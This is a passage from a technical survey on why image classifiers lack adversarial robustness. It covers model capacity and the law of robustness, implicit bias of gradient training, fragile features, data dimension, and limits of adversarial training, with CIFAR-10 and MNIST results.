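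Additional real photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points, but generated images raised it by even more without adding any new information about the world. The 8.7-point gain may therefore have come largely from having more images to train on, and it does not measure how much information the original dataset lacked. A better test would add real photographs to a very large synthetic training set, because any further improvement would be hard to attribute to the number of images alone.

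## Too little model capacity

A learner can only return a classifier that its model can represent, however much data it has. Capacity is the range of functions a model can represent, and researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters. A network can have too little capacity in three ways. It may have no parameter setting that gives a robust classifier. It may be able to fit its training examples, but only with a function so steep that small perturbations change the output a lot. Or a robust setting may exist, but training finds one only in a larger network. More parameters would help in all three cases, so researchers cannot identify the cause from a rise in robust accuracy with size alone.

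### Wider and deeper networks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a series of networks on MNIST, doubling the width of every layer each time. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. Small networks could learn to classify the digits with ordinary training, but with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.3 they assigned every image to the same class. No perturbation can change that prediction, but it is correct for only about 10% of the digits.

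In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimate from a published plot that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then rose slowly to about 95% at 3 million.

Mądry and colleagues explain the collapse by the shape of the decision boundary. A straight line may separate two sets of points, but the boundary has to bend to also avoid a box around every point. The small networks would then be unable to represent a robust classifier. But their large robust network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than compare pixels with fixed thresholds. A smaller network might therefore be able to represent a similar classifier but not learn it. The unused filters are not conclusive evidence of this, because most of the parameters are in later layers.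 Removing unused parts from a robust network until its accuracy falls would be a direct test.

One CIFAR-10 experiment compared a standard network with one ten times as wide, which has roughly 100 times as many parameters. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

| Training | Width | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 92.7% | 0.8% |
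| Ordinary | tenfold | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | standard | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial | tenfold | 87.3% | 45.8% |

With adversarial training, the additional width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. It gave almost no robustness with ordinary training. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but remained vulnerable to a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner.

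In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues varied the depth and width of wide residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10. Their improved method combined TRADES with a smoother activation function and an average of the network's parameters over training.

| Layers and width factor | Parameters | Standard adversarial training | Improved method | Improved method and extra photographs |
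|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 10 | 36 million | 50.8% | – | 62.8% |
| 34, 20 | 186 million | 52.9% | 56.9% | – |
| 70, 16 | 267 million | – | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Without extra photographs, a fivefold increase in parameters added 2.1 points under standard adversarial training. Under the improved method, going from 186 to 267 million parameters added only 0.3. The best network trained on the original images alone beat the previous record by 3.5 points, and Gowal and colleagues still beat it by 3.1 points with a network the same size as the previous record holder's. Size mattered more with the extra photographs, where a network 7.4 times as large gained 3.1 points.

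Depth helped slightly more than width. A network with 46 layers and a width factor of 15 took about as long to train as one with 28 layers and a factor of 20, but its robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher without extra photographs and 0.66 points higher with them.

Another experiment suggests that the networks trained on the original images were too flexible. The usual training method includes a penalty on large weights, which restricts the functions a network can reach in practice. Removing the penalty lowered robust accuracy by 5.1 points, more than any increase in size had added.

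### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke study whether a network is large enough to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is a function's steepest slope. If the constant is L, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the sign of the output gives the class, and the output at a training example is exactly 1. If L = 2, no perturbation of that example shorter than 0.5 can change its class.

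In this part of the theory, n is the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions of an input and p the number of parameters. The inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. For example, if 5% of the labels are flipped at random, σ² is 0.19. The law states that, with high probability over the training data, every function f in the model class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − κ has

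Lip(f) ≥ C · (κ/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C is a constant and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The argument is easiest to follow for labels that are pure coin tosses:

1. Take one function f with Lipschitz constant L. Its average value is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1.
2. If the inputs are concentrated, a smooth function rarely takes values far from its average. The probability that f reaches the more distant label is at most about exp(−d/L²).
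3. About half of the examples have that label, so the probability that f fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
4. Rounding the p parameters to a fine grid leaves about exp(p) different functions, again without logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit the data by luck only if p is at least about nd/L².

Solving for L gives √(nd/p). Fitting the examples without requiring smoothness takes only about n parameters, so requiring it multiplies the number of parameters by d. Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough. Their construction puts a smooth bump of the right sign around each training example, which works because random points in high dimensions are far apart.

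Making a network deeper gives almost no advantage if the product of the sizes of its layers' weight matrices stays within reasonable bounds, as it usually does in practice. This holds even though the general formula has Dp in place of p for networks with D layers, which seems to favour depth, as the experiments on CIFAR-10 did. The law also applies to large networks that are compressed after training.

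### The law's numbers for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 colour values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. The two largest networks in the 2020 experiments have more parameters (p) than that. With 300 million synthetic images, nd rises to about 9 × 10¹¹. The table gives √(nd/p), which shows only the order of magnitude of the steepest slope because the constants are unknown.

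| Training images | 36 million parameters | 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 160 | 59 |

If every colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical image is about 14 away from the average image in ℓ2. The largest perturbation within the usual budget is 1.74, about an eighth of that distance. After rescaling, a function that equals +1 or −1 at each image and has a Lipschitz constant of 8 would withstand it. On the original training set, the law would allow even the smaller network to be this smooth, so it does not explain why these networks had a robust accuracy of only 51–57%. If the law applies, a network of 267 million parameters would be too small for 300 million images.

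Bubeck and Sellke prefer to replace d with a smaller effective dimension, since images probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. For MNIST, an effective dimension between 15 and 150 implies that a smooth fit takes 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. The MNIST networks became robust between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ parameters. For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of colour values and predict 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they might have been too small.

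They call these comparisons highly speculative, and the ImageNet prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. They cite a published estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, within the range of existing networks. They caution, however, that a distribution with little spread can behave as if its dimension were higher. If CIFAR-10's effective dimension were also 40, nd would be 2 × 10⁶ for the original images and 1.2 × 10¹⁰ for 300 million synthetic ones.

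### Models that do not fit the noise

The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level σ², which requires memorising some of the random part of the labels. A model that sees each image once has little opportunity to do so. Each image is new to the model until it trains on it, so its error before that step cannot be below σ² on average. The step is one small update among millions and changes the model's answer for that image only slightly. Such a model can stay smooth with far fewer than nd parameters, however large n is.

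Stopping training early has a similar effect. Bubeck and Sellke cite Rice and colleagues' work on robust overfitting as evidence that this works in practice.

The law may not apply to synthetic images for another reason. If a fixed classifier labels them, each image determines its label, even if the label is wrong. The noise level is then zero, and training error can't be below zero. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version of the law may hold without noise, but they think a proof would have to consider how training works as well as what a network can represent.

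The formal theorem does not cover the original CIFAR-10 training set, so the calculation for CIFAR-10 is only an extrapolation. For a conclusion with 95% confidence, the theorem requires nκ² to be at least about 50,800, which is impossible with 50,000 examples because κ is less than 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves the basic law under a weaker condition, but κ would still have to be at least 0.69. κ cannot exceed the noise level, which is 1 for coin-toss labels, so CIFAR-10's labels would have to be mostly noise.

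### Concentration as an assumption of the law

The step in the proof that limits how often a smooth function departs from its average is an assumption about the inputs, called isoperimetry. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0, it requires

P[ |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 · exp(−d t² / (2cL²)),

with a constant c that should not be large. This is a form of concentration of measure. As in the normal Lévy families, nearly all points lie within a distance of order 1/√d of any set that holds a fixed share of the probability.

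Photographs as a whole are much less concentrated than a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 for every colour value. In that Gaussian, adding every point within an ℓ2 distance of 0.49 would expand any set with 5% of the probability to more than 60%. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region of CIFAR-10 that grew only from 5.1% to 5.8% when expanded by the same distance.

The law can still apply here because it also holds for a mixture of concentrated distributions. For example, the data could form 20 equally large, highly concentrated clusters that lie far apart. A classifier that errs on exactly one cluster has a clean error of 5% and almost the same adversarial risk, so the concentration limit is high. But a network that fits noisy labels within the clusters still needs about nd parameters to be smooth. Too little capacity can therefore limit robustness even where the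 concentration limit is high, but this explanation still assumes that each part of the data is concentrated.

The law is weaker when the data is less concentrated. Under a Poincaré inequality, a less demanding assumption, Bubeck and Sellke could prove only a lower bound of order n√d/p. That bound would require about 3 million parameters for a smooth fit to CIFAR-10, instead of 150 million.

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the isoperimetry assumption. For arbitrary distributions on a bounded region, they proved a lower bound on the function's steepness of order n^(1/d), which does not depend on the number of parameters. When many points lie in a bounded space, some must be close together, and if those points have different labels, the function has to be steep. In high dimensions, the points have so much room that the bound barely grows with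 n. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and for 300 million it is 1.006.

Other work in 2026 has extended the law to more settings, but the law still depends on concentration. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers log-concave distributions (a broad family with a single peak), mixtures of unlike components, models with several outputs, and data in which each example depends on the one before. Bubeck and Sellke's proof limits the size of the weights, and they showed that three-layer networks can violate the law if their weights may be arbitrarily large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case, which they had left open.

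### From smooth fits to robust accuracy

Even where the law holds, it does not directly limit robust accuracy. The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, and that slope may occur far from any photograph. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data and still have an extremely small average squared slope. A smooth fit can also be useless on new inputs, as with their construction from bumps, which returns zero for any input that is not near a training example. They call the relation between training error, smoothness and robust accuracy on new data an open problem.

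More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove one connection. Let T be the ordinary training error and ρ the perturbation budget in ℓ2. All errors are mean squared errors, and under attack each example counts at its worst permitted perturbation. Then

robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

An attack can change the output at a training example by at most Lρ, so if the training error is T, the robust training error is at most (√T + Lρ)². The test error is at least σ², with or without an attack. With 5% of labels flipped, σ² is 0.19. If T is 0.04 and Lρ is 0.1, the robust test error exceeds the robust training error by at least 0.10.

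The guaranteed difference is largest for the smoothest functions, because their outputs change little under attacks on the training examples. A model that has memorised noise can therefore look robust in training and do worse on new data, however smooth it is. But the inequality only shows that the robust test error is at least as high as the noise level. CIFAR-10's labels contain too little noise for this to explain the large drop in robust accuracy from training to test images that Schmidt and colleagues found on that dataset.

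More and colleagues then use the inequality to bound the Lipschitz constant. For the class of all functions with a given constant, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with small error, the bound also depends on the budget ρ. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so how a network's size affects robust test error remains an open question.

### Classes that only an enormous network can separate robustly

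Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, ask whether a network of realistic size can represent a classifier that is robust on new data. Fitting a training set robustly takes fairly few parameters. If two classes are far enough apart, some network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, correctly classifies all n training examples of dimension d under attack. Ordinary memorisation takes only about √n parameters. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) connects this difference to ordinary training, which can favour simple features that fit the clean data and neglect more complex robust ones.

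Robustness on new data can require far more parameters. Li and colleagues prove this with a grid of points that has K positions along each of d − 1 axes. A coin toss assigns each point to one of two classes. Points in one class move slightly upward along the last axis, and points in the other move slightly downward. A flat boundary between the upper and lower points classifies all of them correctly, and an efficient algorithm can learn such a boundary from a modest number of examples.

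But an attacker can undo the slight shift, so a robust classifier cannot rely on the last coordinate and has to reproduce the coin toss at each grid position. Such a classifier exists, because neighbouring positions are further apart than twice the budget. With 5 positions per axis and 101 dimensions, however, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ coin tosses. The VC dimension of ordinary networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. For some sequences of tosses, therefore, every network misclassifies a fixed share of the points under attack unless its size is exponential in d.

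If the data lie on a surface with a smaller intrinsic dimension k, the exponent depends on k instead of d. The number of parameters must be of order

(s · √(d/k))^(−k/2),

where s is the ℓ∞ distance between the classes. For CIFAR-10, suppose that s is 16/255, the smallest distance at which a classifier can be fully robust at the usual budget. With k = 40, the formula gives about 160,000, fewer parameters than any of the residual networks from 2020 had. With k = 100, it gives about 10²³. At twice the distance and k = 40, the result is below 1, so the bound has no force. The theorem therefore gives no usable estimate for photographs unless their intrinsic dimension and the distance between classes are known fairly precisely. Li and colleagues also prove that a size exponential in k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, is enough, but only against perturbations that stay on the surface.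 Attackers on CIFAR-10 may leave it.

Photographs may not resemble the hard examples. The coin tosses have no pattern, so a robust classifier has to store them one by one. The classes of photographs follow patterns that networks learn well enough to classify 99% of new images correctly, and some of these patterns may also be robust. Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy reflects the limited expressive power of networks rather than a weakness of existing algorithms. Their theorem shows that this can happen even when the clean task is easy.

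### How much robustness size can add

Experiments by Gowal and colleagues count against that conjecture for much of the shortfall on CIFAR-10. Their network with 36 million parameters had a robust accuracy of 50.8% after standard adversarial training on the original images. The same architecture reached 59.5% when trained with extra photographs and TRADES. It could therefore represent the better classifier all along, so at least 8.7 points of the original shortfall were not due to limited capacity. It is unknown whether the architecture could also represent a classifier near the concentration limit.

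The larger networks could already fit the training set under attack almost perfectly, so any remaining benefit of size must come from a wider choice of robust classifiers or from making them easier for training to find. Below a certain size, extra capacity can help dramatically, as the MNIST networks that gave every digit the same class show. Above that size, larger networks gained little on CIFAR-10, even with half a million extra photographs. If every further 7.4-fold increase in parameters added another 3.1 points, closing a gap of 19 points would take about six such increases, making the network more than 100,000 times as large.

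## Training methods that settle on non-robust classifiers

Even if a model can represent a robust classifier and the data are sufficient to identify one, training may still produce a non-robust one. Many parameter settings usually fit the training set equally well, and a training method's tendency to pick one kind over the others is called its implicit bias. Researchers have mostly studied implicit bias to explain why gradient descent finds networks that work well on new inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that implicit bias can also lead to networks that small perturbations fool.

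Training can also produce a fragile classifier when fragile features improve accuracy on clean inputs, because a network that uses them has a lower ordinary loss than a robust one. Adversarial training removes this advantage by changing the loss, but it has its own limitations.

### Small parameters and large margins

Vardi and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes w·x + b and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is

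N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

and its sign gives the class. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Both losses keep falling as the outputs grow, so the parameters grow without limit once the network classifies every training example correctly. But the ratios between them settle down, and these ratios alone determine the class of every input.

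Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show where the ratios settle. Up to scale, the parameters θ satisfy the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Roughly speaking, training finds small parameters, though not necessarily the smallest, that give every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. For a linear classifier, minimising the size of the parameters moves the boundary as far as possible from the training points, which makes the classifier robust. In a network with a hidden layer, keeping the parameters small can instead make the classifier less robust.

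### Two networks for the same data

A simple example from Vardi and colleagues has d training inputs in d dimensions, all perpendicular to one another and of length √d. Half belong to class +1 and half to class −1. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per training input, fit these data.

In the robust network, unit j has weights 2xⱼ/d and bias −1. It outputs 1 for its own training input and 0 for all the others, because w·x + b is −1 for them. An attacker must move an input by at least √d/2 to activate a second unit, and by the same distance to turn off the unit that is already active.

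In the fragile network, the weights are xⱼ/d and the biases are zero. The outputs for the training inputs are the same as before, but each training input now lies exactly at the activation threshold of every other unit. The attacker adds 4/d times every training input from the opposite class. Each of the d/2 units for that class then outputs 4/d, and together they change the network's output by 2, from 1 to −1. Because these additions are perpendicular to each other, their combined length is only 2√2 in any dimension.

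The following table compares the two networks for d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10. The training inputs have a length of about 55.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 6,148 | 3,073 |
| The same after rescaling the layers | 6,148 | 111 |
| ℓ2 perturbation that changes the class | at least 27.7 | at most 2.8 |

Rescaling means multiplying a unit's weights and bias by a constant and dividing its output weight vⱼ by the same constant, which leaves the function unchanged. The fragile network has much smaller parameters because the inputs are long, so tiny weights can produce an output of 1. The robust network also needs large biases to turn off the other units.

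### The theorem for nearly perpendicular inputs

Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. Suppose there are m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular, and the smaller class makes up a share c of them. Every solution that gradient flow can reach is then vulnerable to a perturbation in the direction

y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ,

with a length of order √(d/(c²m)) at most. Subtracting this perturbation from the examples of class +1 and adding it to those of class −1 changes the prediction for every training example. Yet a network with one unit per example can fit the same data and withstand perturbations of order √d.

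In the proof, the optimality conditions make each unit's weights a weighted sum of training inputs. Moving an input of class +1 against the direction above therefore lowers the input to every unit that pushes the output toward class +1 and raises the input to every unit that pushes it toward class −1. The effects of the m examples add up, while the length of the examples' sum grows only with √m, so with more training examples a smaller perturbation is enough to change the predicted class.

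The same perturbation works against every network that gradient flow can reach on these data, regardless of the network's width and initial weights. One perturbation can also change the predictions of real networks for many images.

For random inputs, the theorem covers only datasets with on the order of √d / log d examples, where d is the input dimension. To test larger datasets, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs with random labels, with d between 100 and 1,000, until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest correct output, and one short perturbation changed the predictions for all of these. Increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

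### Clusters and new inputs

The 2022 theorem also covers only the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new inputs. The data form k Gaussian clusters, each with a single label. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and the standard deviation in each direction is at most 1. A training set with at least k·ln²d examples is likely to include examples from every cluster.

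A network with one unit per cluster classifies nearly all new inputs correctly and withstands perturbations of length √d/8. Gradient flow also reaches a network that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/(c²k)) changes its predictions, where k is the number of clusters and c is now the share of clusters in the smaller class. This perturbation gets shorter relative to the inputs as the number of clusters grows.

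A much simpler method is robust on the same data, so the data do not explain the network's fragility. If the clusters are tight, a rule that gives each input the label of its nearest training example is also accurate, and an attacker needs a perturbation of order √d to change its answer. A larger network would not help, because the result holds for any width. Even a network with as many parameters as Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness requires can therefore end up fragile.

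These theorems describe very high-dimensional data, and their conditions are hard to meet even in 3,072 dimensions. If the standard deviation is 1, Frei and colleagues' condition on the clusters fails even for a single cluster. If it is 1/√d and the cluster means are exactly perpendicular, the condition allows at most nine clusters. The networks in these theorems have a single hidden layer, and the data, unlike photographs, are close to linearly separable.

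The theorems also describe ordinary training, whereas the gap concerns the best robust models, which use adversarial training. In the example with perpendicular inputs, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 2√2 would rule out the fragile network, because an attacker could make that network misclassify every training example. Implicit bias can therefore explain why an accurate network has no robustness, but we need a different argument to explain why robust accuracy is 74% when concentration permits 93%.

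### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) offers another explanation, arguing that images contain patterns that help predict the label but that an attacker can reverse with a small perturbation. People do not notice these patterns, but a network uses any pattern that lowers its loss.

Their main experiment tested whether such patterns generalise to new images. They took training images, perturbed each one until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. A perturbed picture of a dog might then have the label "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, where it did far better than chance. The visible content of the training images could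 not have taught it the right labels, so it must have learned them from the perturbations. The original network had therefore used patterns that predict the class of new photographs.

This account and the implicit-bias theorems describe the same thing in the cluster model. The attack moves inputs along the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by its cluster's label. Frei and colleagues prove that projecting an input onto this direction is enough to classify nearly all inputs correctly. But a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the prediction of a linear classifier that uses it. The direction is thus a predictive but fragile feature, and gradient flow makes the network sensitive to it even though a robust alternative exists.

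In photographs, fragile features may provide information that robust features lack. A network that ignored the fragile features would then lose clean accuracy, as in the trade-off Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Ordinary training would therefore favour them even without any implicit bias.

### Directions that the data do not occupy

Photographs fill a very small part of the space of possible images, so a network can classify nearly all of them correctly and still misclassify images very close to them. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is roughly the number of independent ways its inputs vary near a typical point. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimate that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension between 9 and 32, depending on the method, although each image has 3,072 colour values. For MNIST, whose images have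 784 pixels, the estimates range from 13 to 38.

Suppose photographs lie exactly on a 30-dimensional surface. A classifier could be right everywhere on the surface and wrong at every point a short distance off it. Its clean error would be zero, but an attacker who could move a photograph that far would always succeed. The concentration limit does not rule out such a classifier, because it is only an upper bound on robustness. Ordinary training does not rule it out either, because all its examples lie on the surface.

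*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies the simplest case, in which the data lie in a linear subspace. Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to a unit's weights, so training never changes the part of the random initial weights that is perpendicular to the subspace. This part doesn't affect the output on the data, but an attacker can use it to change the output by moving an input off the subspace.

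Haldar and colleagues object that this vulnerability disappears if training runs long enough, because the trained part of the weights keeps growing until the random remainder is negligible by comparison. They accept that the remainder may matter in practice, since training stops after finitely many steps. A penalty on large weights would also shrink the remainder, yet networks trained with such a penalty are still vulnerable.

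In one model of the data, each cluster lies near a low-dimensional surface and has a random shift in all directions, including those outside the surface. The shift is the same for every point in a cluster, so it indicates the label, and training makes the network respond to it. An attacker can then change the prediction by imitating the shifts of the opposite class. As the number of unused dimensions grows, the bound on the ℓ2 length of this attack falls to a constant, while the bound on its ℓ∞ size falls to zero. This implies that enlarging images without adding useful detail makes a network more vulnerable.

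Attacks that leave the data surface cannot account for all adversarial examples. In the concentric-spheres experiment, the attack never left the sphere that held the data. Haldar and colleagues also find a second perturbation that stays within the data surface, with about the same ℓ2 size as the perturbation in Frei and colleagues' cluster model.

### The dimension of class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how widely the images that a network assigns to a class spread through the space of all images. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 90%. To sample from it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient that raises this probability until it passes 90%.

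They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal components:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal when the dimension is high. In D dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/D), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. The method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples, so its values for networks are lower bounds.

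| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class regions of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class regions of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| Larger photographs of one type of scene | about 20 | about 45 |
| Regions of CLIP for descriptions of such scenes | more than 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

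CLIP matches images to text, so a region for CLIP is the set of images with a high similarity score for a description. Each input image has 150,528 colour values. The region for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, and the trend was similar on ImageNet. Samples from an ordinary network's class regions resembled noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of the samples was recognisable.

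Salvatore and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional class regions cause adversarial examples. They argue that a region that fills most of the space must pass close to every image. They support this with a model in which the region is an ellipsoid with a random centre. As its dimension rises to 3,072, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, and an attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget can move an image by at most 1.74. For real networks, they found that the distance fell toward zero as the dimension rose.

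The correlation does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its regions, so the dimension may have fallen because the networks became more robust. The sampling method would produce this effect. Each search started from random noise and changed it until the probability of the desired class passed 90%. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change is enough, the samples stay nearly as spread out as the noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. In a robust network, the search must change the noise much more, which leaves a visible pattern and lowers the participation ratio.

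Mathematically, a class region has all 3,072 dimensions in any network with continuous outputs, robust or not, because if an image has a probability above 90%, so does every image close enough to it. The participation ratio therefore measures how evenly the samples spread out, not the region's true dimension, and it depends on the starting points. The 90% threshold also affects the comparison, because robust networks typically assign only 60–70% probability even to photographs they classify correctly.

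The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to represent the images that people would recognise as a cat, but the samples from networks start from noise. An ordinary network also recognises most photographs of cats, and a sample of its cat region that contained only those photographs would have a participation ratio of about 10. The measurements do show that networks and people treat noise differently, since people don't confidently see a cat in it.

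To test whether the dimension of a network's class regions affects its robustness, one could train the network to reduce that dimension without using adversarial examples, then measure its robust accuracy. If robust accuracy did not improve, high dimension would be at most a symptom of poor robustness.

Salvatore and colleagues also object to the fragile-features account, because robust networks change their whole class regions and do not just ignore particular features. But ignoring many fragile features could itself change the whole region. Small changes in most directions would then no longer move noise into the class region, and the search would have to build a larger, more structured pattern.

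### What adversarial training leaves unsolved

Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on patterns that an attacker can reverse, and it includes images that lie outside the surface of natural photographs. This addresses the weaknesses of ordinary training, but the trained network can still be less robust than the best possible classifier, for three reasons.

One possible reason training settles on non-robust classifiers is that the attack it uses only approximates the worst perturbation. This is probably not the main cause of the gap between achieved robustness and the concentration limit, because the 2018 CIFAR-10 model lost only about 3 points of robust accuracy when AutoAttack replaced the original, weaker test. If the training attack had been badly inadequate, the drop would have been much larger.

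Adversarial training also minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because a count of errors gives no useful gradient. A classifier with a lower surrogate loss can make more errors. Suppose that under attack one classifier is correct on all ten training examples, but its output is only 0.1 in the right direction on each. Its average logistic loss is 0.64. Another has outputs of 3 in the right direction on nine examples and 1 in the wrong direction on the tenth. Its average loss is only 0.18, although its robust accuracy is 90% and the first classifier's is 100%. A sufficiently flexible network could produce large correct outputs on all ten, but a less flexible one may misclassify difficult examples to lower the loss on easy ones.

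Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for training examples that robust training consistently fails to learn. For each architecture, they trained 60 models, using six training methods with ten random starting points each. Four of the methods were forms of adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from the predicted probabilities of a robust "teacher" network. They examined each model when its robust test accuracy peaked, before it began to overfit. The table shows how many training images, apparently out of CIFAR-10's 50,000, all 60 models got wrong and how many they all got right.

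| Architecture | Wrong in all 60 models | Right in all 60 models |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| Wide residual network, 28 layers | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| Wide residual network, 34 layers | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Lee and Chung attribute these failures to limited capacity, since larger networks learn most of the images that small ones get wrong. But the training method matters too. When ten 34-layer networks were trained with each method, the number of images that all ten got wrong ranged from 2,579 to 9,682. The architecture could therefore fit thousands of images that some methods left unlearned. The 1,559 images that every method left unlearned make up only about 3% of the training set, and some may have ambiguous labels.

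Trying to fit every difficult example can make a classifier even less robust. Lee and Chung analyse a two-layer network that cannot use the robust feature of a few training examples. If the teacher is confident about those examples, their loss remains high, and training keeps adjusting the network until it memorises the random noise in them. This noise eventually outweighs the robust feature the network learned from the other examples. A teacher that gives both classes equal probability on the difficult examples avoids the problem. Lee and Chung assume that the network cannot use the feature, so their result explains the consequences of that inability but not how it arises on photographs.

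### Linear transformers that reach the robust optimum

Adversarial training does find the best possible robust classifier in at least one setting. Kumano proved this in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) for a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The model receives correctly labelled examples together with a new input that an attacker has perturbed, and must classify the new input. It learns each task from the examples, without any change to its parameters.

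Every task has two Gaussian classes with opposite means. All tasks share the same mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, except for a random rotation that differs from task to task. The attacker may move an input by an ℓ2 distance ρ that is shorter than μ. Before the rotation, the best robust classifier is linear, with weights

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and the number τ solves τ‖w‖ = ρ. Without an attacker, τ is zero, and directions with little variance can receive very large weights. A larger budget raises τ and reduces those weights.

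For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second feature is more reliable on clean inputs, but an attacker with a budget of 1 can reverse it.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 2 and 50 | less than 0.0001% | more than 99.9% |
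| Best against a budget of 1 | 1.13 and 0.64 | 1.1% | 12.9% |

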